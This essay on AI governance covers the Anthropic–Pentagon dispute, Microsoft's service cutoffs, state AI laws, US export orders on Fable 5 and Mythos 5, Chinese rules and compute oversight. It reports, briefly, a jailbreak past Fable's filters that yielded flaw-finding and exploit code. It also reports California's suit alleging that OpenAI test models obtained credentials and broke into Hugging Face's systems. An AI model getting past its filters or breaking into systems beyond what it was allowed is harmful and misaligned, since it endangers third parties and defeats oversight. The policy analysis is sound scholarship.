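A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether a private rule can bind a powerful government. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms were looser than Anthropic's commercial policy. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either prohibition and could not directly see how the department used the model. The software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

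In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as part of a new deployment. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He warned that the department might instead treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

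Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On August 27 the district court in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law Hegseth had used. The judge also treated the department's ability to choose its own AI vendor as undisputed. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate order, under a 2018 procurement law, that excludes Claude from the department's supply chain. The majority reasoned that balancing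 the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. The full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

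The outcome matters for private rules in general. At the hearing in May, the two judges in the majority suggested that the unpredictability of AI models and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could justify treating Claude as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. All large AI models are unpredictable to some degree, so if distrust is enough to decide which ones are treated as a risk, a vendor that insists on its own limits may give the government grounds to exclude it.

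For about a year, the American military used Claude under limits written by a private company, and Anthropic kept those limits despite heavy pressure. That is evidence of the companies' power, but the limits depended on the department's willingness to follow them. Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude on other terms, but it could not stop the department from pursuing autonomous weapons with someone else's model. Hegseth told the company that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

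This also weakens one criticism of Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the appeals court, objects to a vendor "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). A refusal to sell is a veto only if the buyer has no other supplier. The objection would be much stronger if one model were far ahead of the rest, or if every leading developer insisted on the same two restrictions.

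### Two cases at Microsoft

Microsoft had already cut off some services to a military customer before Anthropic's negotiations became public. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) announced nine days later that its standard terms prohibited such use and that the law firm Covington & Burling would investigate. On September 25, Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

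The investigators examined Microsoft's own accounts, emails and other business records, but not the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, Microsoft's president, Smith, thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access. A cloud company that keeps its privacy promises may therefore be unable to find out on its own that a customer is breaking its rules.

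According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company discussed the suspension with the ministry and gave it a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. This was the closest thing to an appeal. Microsoft wrote the rule, commissioned the investigation and judged the reply. The people whose calls the unit had allegedly recorded had no part in the process.

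This case supports the view more clearly than any other here, because Microsoft withdrew a service from a foreign defense ministry under its own terms, with no sign of an order from Washington. The practical effect may have been small, though. Microsoft's summary mentions press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. The digital rights group EFF had asked Google and Amazon how they were keeping their own human rights promises, and neither gave a substantive answer. One company's rule restrains a customer only if the customer's other suppliers have and apply a similar rule.

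The second case concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press, citing current and former court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (PBS's *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). The two sides still disagree about who acted.

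Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the ICC throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. Both statements could be true if Microsoft, or the court at Microsoft's urging, disconnected only that official and kept the court's service running. The court declined to comment.

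A Microsoft representative later told a committee of the British Parliament that the decision had been the court's, "not Microsoft's". The company then apologized for an inaccuracy in this evidence and asked the committee to correct it, but maintained that the ICC made the decisions about user access (Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*). Heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* adds that Microsoft's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the company merely provides a technical platform, so customers must decide which employees get access, and that Microsoft would no longer intervene in such cases. "No longer" implies that it had intervened in some way, but this report is secondhand and leaves open who disconnected the account.

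In either version of events, the pressure came from American sanctions. Microsoft applied its own rule in the Israeli case, whereas here a US government rule took effect through its service. An official who loses an account may not be able to tell whether the company or the government made the rule.

### When companies help to write the law

Private rules also shape public ones. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They may revise the framework but must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed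 three months later, takes a similar approach.

SB 53 lets an official outside the company act when a developer breaks its own safety framework, which no outside official could otherwise do. The developer still writes most of the framework. The law lists topics it must address, such as how the company assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but the company sets the thresholds. The law therefore works best against companies that have already made demanding promises, since those that promise little can easily comply.

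Anthropic has gone further and drafted legislation. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators of AI models would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

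The draft seems narrower than what Amodei had asked for in public. In a June essay, which Rozenshtein quotes, he argued that the government should be able to block a model found "to present unacceptable risks" after an outside assessment, with protection against political favoritism. An unacceptable risk need not be imminent. One innocent explanation for the difference is that Anthropic had by then spent months fighting what it saw as arbitrary government action, which a court hearing guards against. But this sort of difference also favors the company writing the draft, and the public could not have seen it without the leak.

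On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed starting with an agreement among AI laboratories, rather than with a legislature, to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower number means better prediction. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words.

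Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. Such training can make a model much better at writing software but no better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

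This is a serious technical disagreement, and a government probably could not settle it without the companies' data. But the choice of measure would also determine which company reaches a limit first. A perplexity limit would be easier on a company that has invested heavily in reinforcement learning than on one that relies on larger pre-training runs. If regulators adopted a measure that the industry had chosen, their rules would favor the same companies that the measure does.

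### Do the companies know best?

The usual defense of private rules is that only developers know enough to write workable ones. Amodei made this argument to the Pentagon in an email of January 15, 2026, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes. He wrote that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of how its models behave, including their "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running its own operations.

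The defense is sound for some rules. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, so it could judge better than the department how often Claude makes mistakes. Someone without that experience might write a rule that a model cannot follow, or one that it follows while doing harm in some other way.

However, writing rules for use takes more than knowledge of the model. The department knew how it used Claude, and Anthropic did not. Microsoft learned from a newspaper what one of its customers might be storing. Both companies had written rules about how customers could use their products without being able to see that use. Some rules also depend very little on technical knowledge. Engineers can estimate how often a model will misidentify a target, but they have no special expertise on whether a state should record the phone calls of a civilian population. Companies also owe much of their advantage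 in knowledge to secrecy, and whether public bodies can check what companies tell them is a separate question.

### How far the home state's permission reaches

The main objection to the whole view is that companies make rules only where their home state lets them. Froman, president of the American think tank Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the government, not the companies, will determine whether a model or a particular use is too dangerous. He had in mind the Pentagon dispute and an export order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within hours.

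These events count against the strong version of the claim. Bremmer and Suleyman expected companies to set AI's direction for a few years whatever the US government did. Less than three years later, the government took two of the most capable models off the market with a single letter.

They count much less against the weaker version. Froman himself notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and calls its interventions "ad hoc legal contortions". The export order specified whom Anthropic had to exclude, but not how Claude should answer a doctor, how long Anthropic should keep the doctor's questions or when it could close the hospital's account. A government can overrule a company on one matter and leave thousands of others to the company's documents, because it either approves of them or has never examined them.

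The hospital in Toronto would be subject to OpenAI's rules every time it used GPT-5, and might go years without being affected by an American order, though it could not count on that. The companies' rules apply by default, but the American government can replace them at short notice, and the hospital, its patients and the province that funds it have no vote there.

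## The view that the companies' home states govern

The American government can override a company's rules because the company is American. People who hold the second view conclude that a few home states, mainly the United States and China, govern advanced AI, and that companies decide only what those states leave to them. They draw on an old idea about how a country can turn other countries' dependence on its trade into political power.

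### How dependence becomes power

The economist Albert Hirschman developed this idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He separated two effects of trade. The supply effect is the strength a country gains from what it imports, such as fuel for its army. The influence effect is the power it gains from being able to stop trading. That power depends on how much the other country gains from the trade and how hard it would be for that country to find another partner. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's, so a break would have badly hurt Bulgaria but hardly affected Germany.

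The threat is weak if the dependent country has a good substitute, or if the stronger country would lose about as much as the weaker one. Hirschman also assumed that a sovereign state can stop its own traders. That is less certain when the trader sells a service that no export law clearly covers.

Hirschman mostly considered trade between pairs of countries. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the argument to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). In networks such as international payments, most traffic passes through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can use it to cut others off and to watch what passes through. Farrell and Newman call the first the chokepoint effect and the second the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could observe every cell. After the attacks of September 2001, the US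 Treasury obtained records from SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks, on the orders of the European Union and under pressure from Washington.

Both effects require that users cannot easily bypass the hub and that the state has legal authority over whoever runs it. Farrell and Newman add that the state needs institutions that can use that authority. To cut off only some users, the operator must also know who its users are. To monitor users, the state needs someone to have kept records that it can access.

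A frontier model offered through an API meets several of these conditions, because every request passes through the provider's computers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations in September 2025 by monitoring use of its coding agent. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. But the company, rather than its home state, did the monitoring and decided to publish the result. With an open-weight model, neither the developer nor its home state could have detected the campaign in this way.

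### From shipping chips to using them abroad

American export controls on AI began with hardware. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses to sell advanced AI chips, and the tools for making them, to China. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but BIS also claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American machines or software, so it could give orders to factories abroad that used them. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that fell just under the performance limits, and BIS changed the limits a year later.

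In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips that sorted countries into tiers. It also added model weights to the control list for the first time, though only those of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, leaving companies unsure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

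None of this prevented a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a third country. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power over the internet fell outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS authority over remote use, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

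BIS found a way to act under its existing powers. Its rule of November 19, 2026 leaves most of the old position on remote use in place and applies the license requirement to the chips instead. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's parent is headquartered in one of those places.

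The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and so scores about 16,000, which puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s. Even at that peak speed, 750 chips would need about two years for a training run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than a frontier developer. Data centers linked to share work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

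The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. It exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters or parents. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore need a license for chips that Microsoft can install in Malaysia without one. As a result, American companies will probably own more of the computing power in these countries, which would give Washington a claim to jurisdiction over more of it.

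BIS normally drafts its own rules, but it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written this one (BIS, 2026). Politics also influenced its timing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

### The order of June 2026

Export controls came to cover AI models in a much less orderly way. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review system in which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence,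 would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order expressly did not authorize any mandatory license for releasing a model. Collin Hogue-Spears, a software security executive, said in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that voluntary review was the most the president could set up without Congress.

One week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, a way past the filters that separate Fable from Mythos. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, rents it computing power and competes with it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which set off a 24-hour scramble in the government, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp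 Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company immediately needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Lutnick gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, while older Claude models stayed available.

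Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. The letters are confidential, and BIS can send them without consulting the public. BIS had sent them fairly regularly to American suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment to restrict sales to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

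Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 he exempted a list of trusted partners using Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use the model, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable remained unavailable. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls after BIS had evaluated what he called "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned worldwide the next day.

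Anthropic made concessions to get the export controls lifted. It agreed to find and fix weaknesses in its models, contribute to standards for later ones and tell officials about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power for research. The duty to report malicious use lets the US government see more of what passes through Anthropic's computers, a mild form of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

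### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a BIS regulation, covers cases with an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), nobody had used these grounds before to require a license for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose.

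Both grounds also depend on treating access to a model as an export. Under BIS's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released", meaning that the foreigner learns how it works. Someone who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. BIS's rule on foreigners in the United States covers source code, which people can read, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

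The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could distill Fable, which would transfer some of the technology after all. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the comparison with object code weakens this argument too, because BIS doesn't treat the mere possibility of reverse engineering as a release.

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower basis, that particular answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build something already on the control list, such as certain hacking tools. That theory might have justified blocking those answers, but to justify blocking all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate them from the rest.

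Legion LegalTech, a start-up and Anthropic customer that makes AI tools for litigation and has employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on June 23, as The Star reported in *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that no statute gave Commerce this power and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize executive decisions of great economic or political importance. That doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February. Legion told the court that losing Fable was eroding its viability as a business.

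Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, says in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. No judge ruled on the letter. In the separate dispute over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined the government's evidence and called the record "slim". The June order had its full effect within hours and was over in 18 days, before a court would normally decide such a case. So a future order could work just as well in the short run even if it is unlawful.

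### The dispute about the jailbreak

Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic said the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

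These are Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a great deal of money at stake. But it names the models, so others who have the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The government has published no technical evidence for its side. Anthropic is also the source of the claim that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

The two sides may have been arguing about different things. Anthropic's tests concern what Fable produced on one occasion. An official might worry more about what the filters were holding back, since Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was better at hacking than nearly any human. If one technique gets past the filters, another might reach the dangerous abilities behind them. Anthropic answers that it had set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a small breach would expose only harmless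 work. That is plausible, and at the end of June nobody had published a broader jailbreak that would disprove it.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, sees two possible standards behind the disagreement. A government can restrict a model because it adds to what an adversary could already do, or simply because it has a dangerous ability. The first standard leads to few restrictions but requires officials to know what every other model in the world can do. The second is easier to administer and would cover nearly every frontier model. Officials who choose it can reasonably argue that they cannot take a capability back once it has spread.

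Nobody outside the government knows which standard Lutnick applied. One report, based on a single source, said officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would suggest a third motive, but Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. Some observers suspected that the order continued the Pentagon's quarrel with the company. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

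### What has followed since July

The order changed how at least one other company released a model. At the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26 and did not release it widely until July 9. A White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted" (Hogue-Spears, 2026, *China's "Mythos moment" is coming*). OpenAI described the delay as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

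Formal rules have moved in the other direction. Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS could work out which technical features made a model a concern and publish a control based on them, so that every developer would know the threshold. The November rule instead removes the control-list category for model weights that the diffusion rule had created. The main steps in American export control on AI now look like this:

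| What BIS controlled | Since | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips sold to China | October 2022 | In force, after many changes |
| Weights of the most capable closed models | January 2025 | Never enforced; category removed in November 2026 |
| Any foreigner's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12, 2026 | Withdrawn on June 30 |
| Chips in data centers that serve Chinese-owned companies | November 19, 2026 | In force, with public comments due by January 19, 2027 |

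The export rules specify how much computing power a cloud company may provide to a Chinese customer, but they give no comparable number for how capable an AI model can be before its developer receives a letter.

### China's powers over models and minerals

China published a procedure for releasing AI services three years before the United States improvised one. Since August 2023, anyone offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people has first had to pass a government security assessment and file the algorithm. Regulators can ask where the training data came from, how the algorithm works and what safety controls it has. They also enforce political limits on what the service may produce. Companies had filed 346 services by April 2025.

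Hogue-Spears argues that this system is intrusive but predictable, since companies know in advance what evidence to prepare. Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, 16 days after the rules took effect. When a Chinese model reaches the level of Mythos, he expects Beijing to extend the filings to dangerous capabilities by adding tests for hacking ability and controls on retraining. The comparison with a confidential letter on a Friday afternoon is fair on predictability. But American companies and customers could sue, and Anthropic won most of its case against the Pentagon in one court. A Chinese developer is much less likely to defeat its government in court.

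The filing rules apply to services for the public in China, not to research or internal tools, and they give Beijing little control over what foreigners do with Chinese models. The government has other powers over the companies themselves. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up, for about $2 billion. In August the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

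Such restrictions would conflict with Chinese developers' practice of publishing weights, which is largely how they have won foreign users. British and American government testers ran one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3 from July 2026, on a simulated company network that an attacker needed 32 steps to take over. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

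Beijing can order Moonshot to keep its next model closed, but it cannot recall the copies of the last one that people have already downloaded. If Chinese companies offered their models only through APIs, their government would gain the power to cut foreigners off and perhaps to see what they ask. China would also give up what Hogue-Spears considers its most successful way of spreading its AI abroad, especially in poorer countries. Customers who chose a Chinese model because nobody could switch it off would have less reason to choose a closed one.

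China's power over minerals fits Hirschman's account better, because buyers cannot quickly build refineries elsewhere. After restricting gallium, China required export licenses in April 2025 for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them. In October 2025 the Ministry of Commerce claimed authority over foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It planned to decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips. This approach closely resembled the American rules that cover goods made in foreign factories with American technology.

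Neither government was willing to accept the full consequences of these measures. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October 2025, China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions to affiliates of the foreign companies on its lists, and it has since continued that suspension until January 10, 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Each country has a reason to hold back because it depends on something the other controls, but most other countries have nothing comparable to bargain with.

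### California's case against OpenAI

A company's home state can be a US state such as California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over an incident in July. OpenAI had been testing models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

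Woodward and Rogoyski give some support to that argument. They reject the popular view that the models went rogue, and blame the people who turned off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Whether that makes OpenAI legally responsible is for the court to decide.

A lawsuit is slow and usually comes after the harm, but it lets both sides demand evidence from each other, so California may learn how OpenAI ran its tests. Commerce, by contrast, acted in June on a report from another company. A judgment or settlement could also require specific changes to OpenAI's testing, which would affect a model before anyone outside the company used it. Congress could take away some of this power by overriding state AI laws, as the Trump administration asked it to do in March 2026, but it has not done so.

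### Stopping a model and governing one

The June order shows that the United States can stop a model. The government ended the use of Fable 5 worldwide with one letter, and Anthropic complied within hours although it thought the government was wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier AI is now a privilege that the producing state can withdraw, even from its allies. No company's terms of service protect customers against such a withdrawal.

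Governing a model takes more than this, and the government lacked some of what it needed. The warning it received came from a company with several conflicting interests in Anthropic. Rasser notes that it remains unclear whether anyone independent checked the claim, although Commerce has its own center for testing models. The government's legal authority was also doubtful. According to Sacks, it wanted Anthropic to repair a filter or withdraw one model, but its means were too crude for that. Export law offered only a license requirement based on nationality, which Anthropic could not apply to its users, so Americans lost access too, although the order did not cover them.

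Rasser proposes graduated responses. A narrow jailbreak would require a repair and monitoring, a more serious misuse risk would mean restricted access, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. An independent agency would check the evidence first, within 72 hours in an emergency. Officials would have to publish findings, and orders would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. He would give this agency the mandatory review power that the June 2 order expressly avoided. Critics reply that the industry or the president's allies would capture such an agency. Rasser answers that the outcome in June already depended on which chief executive could reach which cabinet secretary.

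Defenders of the home-state view reply, with good reason, that a government able to stop a model can bargain for almost anything else. Anthropic trained a new filter while Fable was off, and says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. OpenAI delayed a release without being ordered to. The power to stop a model helped to produce these changes in how companies build and release them. The strict claim that Washington can only switch models off therefore understates its power.

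But an agreement with one company is a poor substitute for a rule. Another developer with the same weakness in its filters has no published standard to meet, and a future administration could drop or tighten the arrangement without telling anyone. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which affects users everywhere but was settled between Anthropic and American officials. Export control of chips is further developed. BIS has thresholds, licenses and reporting duties that it has corrected over four years, although these determine who gets computing power and do not govern how a model behaves.

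Hirschman's conditions also limit how often a home state can stop a model. In June most customers could fall back on an older Claude model or one of OpenAI's, so the shutdown gave Washington little power over them. Rasser warns that each unpredictable interruption pushes customers toward Chinese models, which are cheaper, nearly as good and outside Washington's control. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors had to consider that the government might switch off the company's products again.

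The order also worked only because Fable's weights were on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published them on June 9, Lutnick's letter three days later could have stopped the company from distributing more copies, but people abroad who had already downloaded the model could have kept using it.

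## The view that concentrated computing power makes public oversight possible

Anyone who had downloaded Fable's weights would still have needed chips to run them. Chips can't be copied as easily as weights, and a few companies own most of them. People who hold the third view think public bodies can govern AI through those companies. A regulator could learn from a cloud company who is training a very large model, and could have the company stop serving a developer that breaks the law.

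*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of this view. The paper has nineteen authors, from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, who did not all favor the same policies but agreed that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than the other things AI needs.

### Why compute and not data or algorithms

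Large amounts of compute are detectable because they need a lot of space and power. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes, and needs cooling, permits and a connection to the grid. A dataset or an algorithm, by contrast, can be stored on a disk in a drawer. However, an observer outside a data center can't see what runs in it, and most large data centers hold mainly ordinary servers.

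Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever has the chips can keep others from using them. It is much harder to keep people from using an algorithm once someone has published it. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Third, compute is quantifiable. A regulator can count chips and look up their speed and memory. The amount of data is a poorer guide to its value, and algorithms have no natural unit.

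The chip supply chain is so concentrated that rules for a few firms, such as TSMC and ASML, can affect nearly every advanced AI chip, whereas data comes from millions of websites and people.

Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the trained model that results, on these properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
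| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgments, not measurements. The last column explains why they want oversight to begin during training. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, but a single copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen, so a regulator who waits until people are using the model will struggle to find every copy.

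Sastry and colleagues think public bodies could use compute to improve three capacities. The first is visibility, or knowing who is building and running advanced AI. Governments could, for example, keep an international register of AI chips or require reports of very large training runs. The second is allocation, or influencing who builds what, perhaps by giving researchers compute for defensive uses of AI.

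The third is enforcement, where the ideas are more speculative. Chip designers could limit how fast chips exchange data, which would make it harder to join them into a large cluster. Under multiparty control, a risky training run could go ahead only if several parties agreed.

In terms of governance capacity, compute can give a public body knowledge and practical means, but a legislature still has to supply the authority.

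### What a cloud company could do for a regulator

Governments already combat money laundering by requiring banks to check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious payments. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a similar arrangement for compute providers, which would act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As a securer, the provider protects its buildings, machines and network so that nobody steals a developer's model weights. Heim and colleagues think current security is good enough against opportunistic thieves but not against state-backed hackers.

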